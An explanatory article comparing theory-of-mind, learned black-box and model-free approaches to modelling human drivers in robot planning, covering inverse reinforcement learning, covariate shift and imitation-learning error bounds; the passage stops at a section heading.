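# Theory of mind versus learned black-box human models for robot planning

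## Three ways for a robot to account for people when it plans

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with machines working near or alongside people. Planning is harder around people because the result of a robot's action depends partly on what they do next, which in turn depends partly on the robot. Engineers have approached this problem in three ways. A *theory-of-mind model* assumes that a person acts, at least roughly, to maximise some reward, which engineers then estimate from the person's behaviour. (Psychologists use "theory of mind" more broadly, for the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to others.) A *black-box model* is a flexible learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts a person's actions from a description of the situation, without assuming anything about goals. *Model-free reinforcement learning* uses no model of the person,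 and the robot improves its own behaviour by trial and error. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares the three in a driving task, and the definitions here largely follow that paper.

A car in the middle lane is closing on a slow truck. The lane to its left is open, but another driver is approaching in that lane from slightly behind. If that driver would brake for a car moving over, the best plan is to move over now. If the driver would hold speed, moving over now risks a collision, and the best plan is to slow down and move over behind the other driver. The vehicles' positions and speeds are identical in both cases, so the best plan depends on how the driver would respond to something the car has not yet done.

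Autonomous cars have traditionally predicted where other vehicles will go and planned to stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that this makes the cars drive defensively, in ways other people find hard to read. Their planner anticipates that another driver will brake in response to the car, so it merges ahead, whereas a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind. The effect of the robot's actions on what the person does is called *influence*, and much of the disagreement over human models is about how well each kind captures it.

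### The robot's objective, and replanning

Let $x$ stand for the state of the road, that is, the position, speed and heading of both cars. At each time step the robot chooses an action $u_R$ (an acceleration and a steering input) and the human driver chooses an action $u_H$. The state then changes according to ordinary vehicle physics:

$$x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t).$$

The designer gives the robot a reward $r_R(x, u_R, u_H)$ that goes up with forward progress and down with collisions, straying over lane markings and leaving the road. Writing whole sequences of actions in bold, the robot wants the plan $\mathbf{u}_R$ with the highest total reward over the next $T$ steps:

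$$R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t).$$

The robot controls only $\mathbf{u}_R$. It cannot evaluate a plan, let alone pick the best one, until something fills in $\mathbf{u}_H$.

Planning to the destination would take too much computation, so the robot looks only a short distance ahead (five steps, in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues). It finds the best plan over that horizon, executes the first action, observes what the driver did, and plans again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. Replanning limits the effect of small prediction errors, since the robot replaces its forecast after each step. It helps much less when the model is wrong about how the robot's actions influence the driver. A robot whose model wrongly implies that nobody ever gives way will plan to wait, observe a driver who had no reason to give way, and plan to wait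 again.

### Theory of mind: a driver with a reward

A theory-of-mind planner fills in $\mathbf{u}_H$ by supposing that the driver is also optimising something. The usual form of the driver's reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$r_H(x, u_H, u_R; \theta) = \theta^\top \phi(x, u_H, u_R).$$

The designer writes the features $\phi$ by hand. Swamy and colleagues use closeness to the other car, closeness to the lane edges, forward progress, control inputs beyond comfortable limits, and leaving the road. Only the weights $\theta$, which express how much the driver cares about each feature, have to be learned.

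Even with the weights in hand there is a difficulty, because the driver's best action depends on what the robot is about to do, which depends on what the driver is about to do, and so on. Treated in full this is a two-player game. Games of this kind are very expensive to solve, and it is doubtful that people solve them at sixty miles an hour. Sadigh and colleagues cut the regress short by letting the driver respond to the robot's plan as if that plan were fixed:

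$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R; \theta) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H; \theta),$$

where $R_H$ is the driver's reward summed over the horizon. The robot then optimises its own plan with this response built in:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R; \theta)\big).$$

The robot therefore solves one optimisation problem inside another. For every plan it considers, it works out how a driver with weights $\theta$ would respond, then scores the plan and response together. Taken literally, this assumes the driver knows a plan that exists only in the robot's computer, and Swamy and colleagues say outright that this amounts to mind-reading. The defence is that over a short horizon a driver can extrapolate fairly well from what the robot's car is already doing.

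Depending on the reward, the 2016 planner cut in ahead of a driver to make them slow down, straddled two lanes to get them to move into a third, or backed up slightly at a junction to get them to go first. These behaviours came from the optimisation, and nobody had programmed them as signals. A user study suggested that real drivers respond in roughly the intended direction.

### Learning the weights from behaviour

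The weights come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates the reward that best explains observed behaviour. This reverses ordinary planning, which derives actions from a reward.

Real drivers are never exactly optimal for any simple reward, so the estimation needs some allowance for error. The standard one is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

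$$P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x^0, \mathbf{u}_R; \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H; \theta)\big)}{\int \exp\big(\beta R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \tilde{\mathbf{u}}_H; \theta)\big)\, d\tilde{\mathbf{u}}_H}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ every trajectory is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability concentrates on the best one. If one trajectory earns one more unit of reward than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely at $\beta = 1$ and about 150 times as likely at $\beta = 5$. When the reward is linear in $\theta$, doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so many papers leave $\beta$ out.

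Inverse reinforcement learning then searches for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Because of the denominator, a trajectory is probable only if its reward is high compared with the rewards of the other trajectories the driver could have taken. Braking when it makes the trip longer is evidence that the driver puts a substantial weight on avoiding collisions, because under a small weight, not braking would have earned a higher reward.

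The denominator is an integral over every possible continuous trajectory, which nobody can compute directly. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoids computing it by using only the shape of the reward near each demonstration. The demonstrations therefore don't have to be the best possible behaviour, only better than small variations on themselves. A driver who brakes smoothly behind a truck is a usable example even if changing lanes would have been wiser.

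The method is slightly inconsistent, because the estimation treats the driver as noisy while the planner above uses only the driver's single best response. This keeps the computation manageable, but the robot plans as though it were certain what the driver will do.

Boltzmann rationality also assumes that a person's errors are independent of one another. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row. With the reward held fixed, the model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, because the earlier choices don't affect its prediction. It therefore can't represent people's habits and persistent biases.

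### Where the assumption of goals comes from

The psychological part of the idea is that people understand one another by inverse planning, which means seeing an action and looking for the goal that would make it sensible. The usual reference is Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Swamy and colleagues cite it, along with work on infants, as evidence that people expect others to act approximately optimally.

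Laidlaw and Dragan trace the exponential formula to Luce's 1959 choice theory and to Ziebart and colleagues, who brought it into inverse reinforcement learning through the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, one chooses the probability distribution that fits what one knows and assumes as little else as possible. In *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan maximises the entropy of a person's choices under a single constraint, that the choices come within some margin of the best achievable value on average. The solution is the exponential form, and $\beta$ is the multiplier on the constraint, so a tighter margin means a larger $\beta$.

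Swamy and colleagues think it doesn't follow, at least not automatically, that a robot should model people this way, and this seems right. The psychological evidence, which is about observers, supports the claim that people attribute goals to each other. That is different from the claim that people's actions are close to optimal for a handful of features an engineer wrote down. A robot needs predictions that lead to good plans, and it may have other ways of getting them, including more recorded driving than any person could watch. The maximum-entropy argument doesn't justify the model either, since it specifies which distribution to adopt given a reward and a margin, but not whether the reward is the right one.

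### Black box: a network in place of the driver

A black-box planner keeps the robot's objective, the physics and the replanning, and swaps out the inner optimisation. In its place goes a learned function:

$$\mathbf{u}_H = f(H_R, H_H, x_R, x_H, \mathbf{u}_R).$$

Here $H_R$ and $H_H$ are the recent states and actions of the robot and the human, $x_R$ and $x_H$ are their current states, and $\mathbf{u}_R$ is the plan under consideration. The output is the driver's predicted plan. Swamy and colleagues used a small network, with three fully connected layers of 128 units each, and trained it to minimise the difference between its predictions and what the driver did in the recordings. The robot then solves

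$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, f(H_R, H_H, x_R, x_H, \mathbf{u}_R)\big).$$

Unlike the basic theory-of-mind model, the network uses the histories. A driver who has been weaving or hanging back for the last few seconds may well continue, and the network can learn that regularity without anyone writing a feature for it. But the architecture has no built-in assumption that drivers dislike collisions, so the network's predictions can reflect this only if it is evident in the recordings.

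Recordings contain the actions each party carried out but not the plans they had in mind, so both kinds of model are trained with executed actions where a plan will later go.

### Why a forecast is not enough

It is tempting to think that the better human model is simply the one with the more accurate forecast. For planning that is incomplete, and the reason lies in how the optimiser works. It starts from some candidate plan, asks how the total reward would change if the plan changed slightly, and moves in the direction of improvement. By the chain rule that change has two parts:

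$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of the robot's own movement. The second is its indirect effect through the driver, and it contains $\partial \mathbf{u}_H^* / \partial \mathbf{u}_R$, the change in the driver's response as the robot's plan changes. If a model sets that derivative to zero, the second term disappears and the robot again treats the driver as an obstacle to avoid, even if the forecast was accurate for the robot's initial plan.

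For a network, the derivative comes from the same backpropagation that trained it. For a theory-of-mind model it takes a little more work, because the response is itself the solution of an optimisation. At the driver's optimum the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $\mathbf{u}_H$ is zero, and it has to stay zero as the robot's plan shifts. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\, \partial \mathbf{u}_R}.$$

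In a toy case, let $a$ be how far the robot moves into the driver's lane and $b$ how hard the driver brakes, and let the driver's reward be $k\,a\,b - \tfrac{1}{2} c\,b^2$. The first term makes braking more valuable the further in the robot is, and the second penalizes hard braking. The driver's best response is $b^* = ka/c$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $k/c$. The more the driver minds a collision relative to hard braking, the more the robot can expect its own movement to open a gap.

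Suppose that the only recordings show the driver alone on the road, so that $a = 0$ and $b = 0$ throughout. A network trained on them will correctly predict no braking at $a = 0$, and will most likely predict no braking for every other value of $a$ too, with a derivative near zero. The theory-of-mind model also predicts no braking at $a = 0$, but its derivative is $k/c$ as long as $k$ is positive. The two models agree on all the data but lead to different manoeuvres. Swamy and colleagues describe this difference between their models after training on a driver in isolation. In the toy case, however, the recordings contain no information about $k$, so its value is whatever the designer started the estimation with. If that had been zero, the theory-of-mind robot would also have waited behind the driver.

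### Model-free: no driver in the equations

Model-free reinforcement learning drops both prediction and online planning. The robot has a *policy* $\pi_\psi(u_R \mid x)$, typically a network with parameters $\psi$, that maps the current state to a probability for each action. During training, the robot drives, collects reward, and adjusts $\psi$ to make actions that turned out well more likely. If drivers tend to brake for a merging car, merging will tend to be rewarded, and the policy can learn to exploit this without representing it as a fact about drivers.

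Swamy and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common baseline for continuous control that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It alternates between two steps. The robot first drives for a while under its current policy and estimates an *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$ for each action, meaning how much better that action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. It then updates the policy to maximise

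$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Without the clipping, a few lucky episodes could swing the policy a long way in a single update. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, say, the objective stops rewarding any increase in a good action's probability beyond 20 per cent. Taking the minimum makes the estimate pessimistic: an update that has made a *bad* action more likely still incurs the full penalty.

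A trained policy runs quickly because it doesn't have to optimise anything while driving. However, it has more to learn than the two model-based planners. They are given the equations of vehicle motion and only have to learn how the human driver behaves, whereas a PPO policy has to learn how steering works as well. The policy is also tied to the objective it was trained on. If a designer decides that the car should be more patient, a planner with a human model can use the new reward without retraining, but a model-free policy needs more training.

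### Data, and the ways it can mislead

*Sample efficiency* is how little data a method needs to reach a given performance. In this field, the difficulty of collecting each data point matters as much as the number of points, and that difficulty depends on who was driving during the recording.

*Off-policy data* comes from behaviour other than the robot's current behaviour, such as recordings of people driving around each other. It is relatively cheap to collect and doesn't put anyone near an unfinished robot. *On-policy data* comes from the robot acting on its current model or policy while a person responds. Standard PPO requires on-policy data because each update needs new driving under the latest policy. In principle, both kinds of human model can learn from either kind of data.

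The case for on-policy data rests on *covariate shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Planning itself causes this shift. Suppose the recordings show a driver reacting to cars that hold a steady speed. The optimiser, searching for high reward, will try plans that cut in sharply, and so will query the network about situations unlike any in its training set, where its errors may be large and can compound over the horizon. The usual remedy is to alternate between fitting the model and using it to drive, so that the training data includes people's reactions to the robot's current behaviour. This exposes people to the robot while its model is still poor. It also only helps with situations the robot actually gets into, so a robot that always waits won't collect data on how people react when it doesn't.

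A theory-of-mind model depends less on having seen the exact situation, since it can recompute the driver's best response to a plan that nobody has tried. Its characteristic weakness is *misspecification*, which means that no setting of the model's parameters matches the real person. If drivers hate having a car in their blind spot and the feature list omits blind spots, inverse reinforcement learning will only find the weights that best fit the listed features, however much data it has. This mismatch can be dangerous. In an example from *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019), an autonomous car begins a lane change because its learned model implies that the neighbouring driver will protect herself and leave room. She follows a slightly different path, and the two cars may collide.

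Dragan compares the models by their *hypothesis space*, the set of human behaviours that a model can represent under some setting of its parameters. A reward with five weights can represent only a small set of behaviours, so a little data is enough to find the best fit, but real people may behave in ways outside that set. A large network can represent far more behaviours, probably including those of real people, but needs correspondingly more data to find them. Dragan also suggests estimating $\beta$ during the interaction, instead of fixing it in advance, as a partial safeguard for the smaller model. When no reward in the model makes a person's actions look sensible, the estimate of $\beta$ falls. The robot can treat the low value as a sign that its model is wrong and spread its predictions more widely.

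The two kinds of model are also less distinct than their names suggest. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that if the reward function is a high-capacity network, fitting it becomes equivalent to imitating the recorded actions, and the theory-of-mind model loses its advantage of needing less data. Assuming that people have goals therefore does little by itself to reduce the data needed, since almost any behaviour fits some reward function. The reduction comes from also assuming that the goals are simple and that the designer has guessed roughly what they are.

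## What theory predicts about data needs, distribution shift and wrong assumptions

Which human model is best depends on how real people behave, so theory can't settle the question. But theory can show what each kind of model relies on when it lacks recorded data. An example with a single variable illustrates most of the issues.

### One driver, three curves

A robot car wants to merge in front of a driver. Let $m$, from 0 to 1, be how far the robot has moved into the driver's lane, and suppose the driver picks a speed $v$, in metres per second, to maximise

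$$-(v-30)^2 - \theta m (v-20)^2.$$

The driver likes to travel at 30, and an intruding car adds a pull towards 20. The weight $\theta$ sets the strength of that pull. Setting the derivative to zero gives the driver's best speed:

$$-2(v-30) - 2\theta m(v-20) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{30 + 20\theta m}{1+\theta m}.$$

Suppose the true $\theta$ is 1, and the robot has observed the driver doing 30 with the lane clear ($m=0$) and 28.33 with a mild intrusion ($m=0.2$). A theory-of-mind model that already has the form of the reward needs only the mild intrusion to find $\theta$. Rearranging the formula gives $\theta = (30-v)/\big(m(v-20)\big) = 1.67/(0.2 \times 8.33) = 1$. The model then correctly predicts a speed of $50/2 = 25$ for a complete merge ($m=1$).

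Without the reward, the curve could continue in many ways. A straight line through the two points falls by 1.67 for every 0.2 of intrusion and reaches 21.67 at $m=1$. A curve that flattens after the last observation stays at 28.33. All three curves pass through both points, so no test on the recorded data can distinguish them. A neural network can represent any of the three, and which one it learns depends on its architecture and training, not on the driver.

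Suppose that merging is worthwhile only if the driver slows below 26 metres per second. A robot using the reward model or the straight line will merge, while one using the flat curve will wait. The line and the flat curve are wrong by the same 3.33 metres per second, in opposite directions, but only the line's error gets corrected, because the robot using it merges and sees the driver slow to 25. The robot using the flat curve never merges, so its new recordings keep agreeing with its model however long it drives.

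The line's error would also lead a robot to choose too small an intrusion. If the robot used the line to find the smallest intrusion that brings the driver's speed below 26, it would pick just over $m=0.48$. At that point the real driver has slowed only to about 26.8, and the speed doesn't fall below 26 until $m$ passes 0.67.

Like the solo recordings in the earlier toy case, observations with $m=0$ give no information about $\theta$, because the driver does 30 whatever its value. The derivative of speed with respect to $\theta$ is $-10m/(1+\theta m)^2$, and with noisy measurements the information in an observation is proportional to the square of this derivative. At $\theta=1$, an observation of a complete merge gives about three times as much information as one at $m=0.2$ and about thirty times as much as one at $m=0.05$. A very large archive of driving in which cars keep well apart may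 therefore give a quite imprecise estimate of $\theta$.

### Drivers the reward cannot describe

For any non-negative $\theta$, the formula keeps the driver's speed between 20 and 30. Some drivers speed up to close the gap when another car crowds them. If such a driver drives at 31 when $m=0.2$, the model's closest fit is $\theta=0$, which describes a driver who ignores the robot. Allowing negative weights makes things worse, because the model then fits this speed exactly at $\theta=-0.45$ but predicts a speed of 38.3 for a complete merge.

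A more dangerous driver slows to 28.33 when the robot edges over, then accelerates to 32 when the robot commits to the merge. The robot estimates $\theta=1$ from the mild intrusion, as before, and merges, expecting the driver to slow to 25. No value of $\theta$ fits both observations. The non-negative least-squares fit is $\theta=0$, so the robot also loses its correct prediction for mild intrusions. A network could fit both observations once it had them, but it would have been no more likely to predict the second from the first.

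### Bias and variance

Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat v$ of the driver's typical speed $v$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v - v)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat v] - v\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat v).$$

*Bias* is the error that would remain after averaging over every dataset the robot might have collected. *Variance* measures how much the prediction changes from one dataset to another. For example, suppose the original driver's speed reading at $m=0.2$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. To a first approximation, the reward model multiplies an error in that reading by 1.8 in its prediction at $m=1$, the straight line multiplies it by 5, and the flat curve leaves it unchanged.

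| Model | Average prediction at $m=1$ | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with unknown $\theta$ | 25.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight line | 21.7 | −3.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Flat curve | 28.3 | +3.3 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

Averaging a hundred readings at $m=0.2$ would cut every standard deviation by a factor of ten but would not change the biases. Even the correct model can make a wrong prediction from a single reading. If the reading is 0.5 too high, the estimate of $\theta$ falls to 0.66, the prediction for a full merge rises to 26.02, and the robot stays in its lane.

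Swamy and colleagues describe theory of mind as a bias in this sense, helpful when data is scarce and harmful, if the assumptions are wrong, when it is plentiful. A rough calculation shows where the balance tips. In least-squares regression with $p$ parameters, $n$ observations and noise variance $\sigma^2$, variance adds about $p\sigma^2/n$ to the average squared error. If a small model has $p_1$ parameters and squared bias $b^2$, and a large one has $p_2$ parameters and no bias, the large one wins once

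$$n > \frac{(p_2 - p_1)\,\sigma^2}{b^2}.$$

If the theory of mind has 5 parameters and the black-box model has 500, with $\sigma=1$ and $b=0.5$, the black-box model overtakes at 1,980 observations. Halving the bias raises that number to 7,920. Neural networks don't follow this formula closely, because their effective parameters are hard to count, but the dependence on $b$ is still informative. A modest improvement to the theory of mind should considerably increase the data a black-box model needs to overtake it.

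The calculation also leaves out covariate shift, which robots that plan can rarely avoid.

### How small errors compound

Researchers developed the theory of this problem for *behaviour cloning*, training a policy by supervised learning to copy an expert's recorded actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of the problem and its remedy.

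Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert at step $t$, in the states that the expert reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average over all steps. Until its first mistake the learner is on the expert's path, so the probability of a first mistake at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that it may be somewhere that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step. Writing $J$ for expected total cost, $\pi$ for the learned policy and $\pi^*$ for the expert,

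$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; \epsilon T^2.$$

With a 1% error rate, the bound is 0.25 for a 5-step task and 100, or total failure, for a 100-step task. If errors didn't compound, the bounds would be 0.05 and 1.

This is a worst case, but there are problems that come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite one by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. In testing it has to use its own previous answer, so one slip makes the following answers wrong too, until another slip happens to reverse it. The expected number of mistakes is

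$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac12,$$

which at $\epsilon = 0.01$ comes to 0.15 over 5 steps and almost 29 over 100.

The remedy is to collect data in the states that the learner itself reaches. The DAgger algorithm (short for "dataset aggregation") first fits a policy to the expert's demonstrations. It then repeatedly runs the current policy, asks the expert what they would have done in each state it reached, adds the answers to the dataset, and refits the policy to all the data collected so far.

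To see why this helps, let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate in the learner's own states, and let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Compare a run in which the learner acts for $t$ steps before the expert takes over with a run in which it acts for $t+1$. They differ by one action, so the expected difference in cost is at most $u$ times the probability that this action is wrong. Adding up all $T$ such differences gives

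$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

With $u=3$, a one per cent error rate and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 3, compared with 100 under the earlier bound. The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. Drifting towards the edge of a lane has a small $u$, but after a crash nothing the expert does will help, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound again grows quadratically with $T$. DAgger also can't guarantee a low $\epsilon$ if no policy in the class can copy the expert in the new states. The number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

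### A human model is not an imitation policy

Swamy and colleagues apply the $\epsilon T^2$ rate to black-box human models as a reason to expect problems from off-policy data. The analogy is useful, but it does not hold in a few respects.

An imitation policy's mistakes carry it into unfamiliar states because the policy chooses the actions. A human model only makes predictions, so its mistakes change the robot's plan, and the real person then responds. Because the robot replans, forecasting errors can accumulate only over the planning horizon. With a horizon of five steps, $\epsilon T$ and $\epsilon T^2$ differ by a factor of five, which matters much less than the difference over a whole journey.

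On the other hand, planning amplifies the model's errors in a way that behaviour cloning does not. The planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and a plan can score highly because the model is wrong about it. Suppose several plans are equally good and the model's errors about them are independent, with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will look $1.5\sigma$ better than it is, the best of 100 $2.5\sigma$ better, and the best of 1,000 $3.2\sigma$ better. Even an unbiased model can therefore produce systematically optimistic plans. A theory-of-mind model isn't immune to this, but its errors on different plans all come from the same few weights, so the optimiser should find fewer plans that score highly by chance.

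The labelling also differs. DAgger needs an expert to say what they would have done, whereas a driver labels the data by reacting to the robot. But the driver reacts only to the plan the robot carried out, so the plans it rejected never get a label. This is why the flat curve in the merging example goes uncorrected.

### Collecting data where good plans go

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) extended this analysis to planners that use a learned model. "Agnostic" means that the real system need not be in the class of models the robot is choosing from. The results are therefore relevant to misspecified human models, although Ross and Bagnell applied them to a helicopter.

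Take a robot that fits a model to one batch of data and computes a policy $\hat\pi$ from it. For any other policy $\pi'$, they prove that

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot \epsilon_{\text{model}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the planner falls short of $\pi'$ on its own model, and $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average error on the training distribution. $C$ is the range of possible costs per step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so the horizon again appears squared. The coefficient $c_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often a policy meets a pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

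If a good policy spends 20 per cent of its time in situations that make up 1 per cent of the data, its coefficient is at least 20. Only better data can lower that figure. If the robot's own policy spends half its time in situations that make up 0.1 per cent of the data, its coefficient is at least 500, and the average of the two is at least 260. Ross and Bagnell argue that this second mismatch is likely in practice. Where data is thin, the model may badly underestimate costs, and the planner steers the robot towards situations where predicted costs are low.

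To solve this, they gather half of each round's data by running the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution. The coefficient for the robot's own policy then drops out of the bound, leaving only $c_{\pi'}$, so the ideal exploration data comes from a near-optimal policy. In their words, the robot should "explore where good policies go". For the merging robot, recordings that stop at $m=0.2$ make $c_{\pi'}$ infinite for any policy that merges, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A modest number of recordings of other people completing merges would change this, but more on-policy data from a robot that always waits would not. Swamy and colleagues similarly suggest that data from people interacting with each other could replace exploration wherever the robot's best policy resembles what people already do.

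Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. In the hovering task, fitting a model to batch data worked well with only one of the three exploration distributions they tried, while the iterative method eventually worked with all three. It also learned to hover in a version of the task where a control delay created dynamics that no model in the class could represent. An older method that used expert demonstrations only in the first round improved for a while and then levelled off, presumably because data from the learned policies came to outnumber the demonstrations. This is why the iterative method takes half its data from each source. Exploration is much harder to recommend for a car than for a simulated helicopter, because it can mean driving close to real drivers to see how they react.

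This result matters for theory-of-mind models because a misspecified model can't fit everywhere, and the choice of data decides where it fits. Suppose the driver drives at 28.33 in the mild intrusion ($m=0.2$) but 24 in the merge ($m=1$), which no single $\theta$ can match. Fitting to the mild intrusion gives $\theta=1$, which wrongly predicts 25 for the merge. Fitting to the merge gives $\theta=1.5$, which is correct for the merge and about 0.6 too low for the mild intrusion, where less is at stake. The procedure guarantees only that it will end with either a good policy or the discovery that no model in the class fits the combined data, in which case the designer needs a better class.

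### How much of the quadratic cost is real

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth came partly from the choice of loss function and the method of analysis. For years, researchers had generally considered it an unavoidable result of learning from recordings alone.

The older argument measures the average error per step and then multiplies by $T$ to allow for a mistake at any step. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a trajectory. They train with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded action. Minimising the total amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation over whole trajectories. For a deterministic expert, the probability of a departure is the same whether one follows the expert and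 checks the learner or follows the learner and checks the expert, so moving from the training states to the learner's own states costs nothing extra. With $n$ demonstrations, a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and a total reward between 0 and $R$, the learner's expected shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon $T$ doesn't appear explicitly in the bound. For a task that either succeeds or fails ($R=1$), with a million candidate policies, a thousand demonstrations and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 0.14 whether the task lasts ten steps or ten thousand. If reward accrues at every step, $R$ grows with $T$, so the bound grows too, but only linearly. Without further assumptions about the set of policies, interacting with the expert can't improve on this bound.

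The result requires the expert's policy to be in the set, a condition theorists call *realizability*, and to share its parameters across time steps, as most neural networks do. A randomising expert slows the rate from $1/n$ to $1/\sqrt n$, and with a reward at every step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow quadratically with the horizon. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the horizon. It did grow in a bracket-matching task, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

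Realizability is the condition that human models are least likely to meet. Foster and colleagues show that under one common measure of misspecification, the unavoidable error is still multiplied by $RT$. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) provides some evidence that misspecification causes horizon dependence in practice. It varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps in tasks where the imitator couldn't observe the full state, and found strong horizon dependence for behaviour cloning and weaker dependence for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little horizon dependence in similar tasks without misspecification. A robot watching a driver also can't observe the full state, because the driver has seen things that the robot's sensors haven't. A short planning horizon helps but may not be enough, since *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a recent result in which misspecification limits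 learning from recordings even when the task lasts a single step.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering and braking, imitation error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system naturally damps disturbances. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Either expert would destabilise the other's system, and the demonstrations don't show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly, and any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well destabilises one of them. The result applies to any learning method that outputs a smooth, deterministic policy, including inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction.

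This result doesn't carry over directly to the planners in this comparison, because the proof relies on the learner not knowing the physics and both model-based planners start with the equations of vehicle motion. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that the problem eases when demonstrations are spread out enough or when the policy commits to several actions at a time, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both kinds of remedy. Dividing the controls into discrete bins has a drawback because, according to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the rounding error adds to the statistical error, and both generally grow with the horizon.

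Noise in the demonstrations affects imitators similarly but forecasters rather differently. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose actions are replaced by noise a fraction $\eta$ of the time, and a learner that tries to match the expert without the noise. If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps $T$, roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. At 5 per cent noise, that is a factor of about 1.3 over 5 steps and about 170 over 100. If the learner can query the noisy expert in states the learner itself reaches, the growth is only polynomial. A black-box human model doesn't face this problem in the same form, because it predicts what the driver will do, including slips. Inverse reinforcement learning is closer to the imitator's problem, because it tries to infer what the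 driver was aiming for.

### What model-free learning pays

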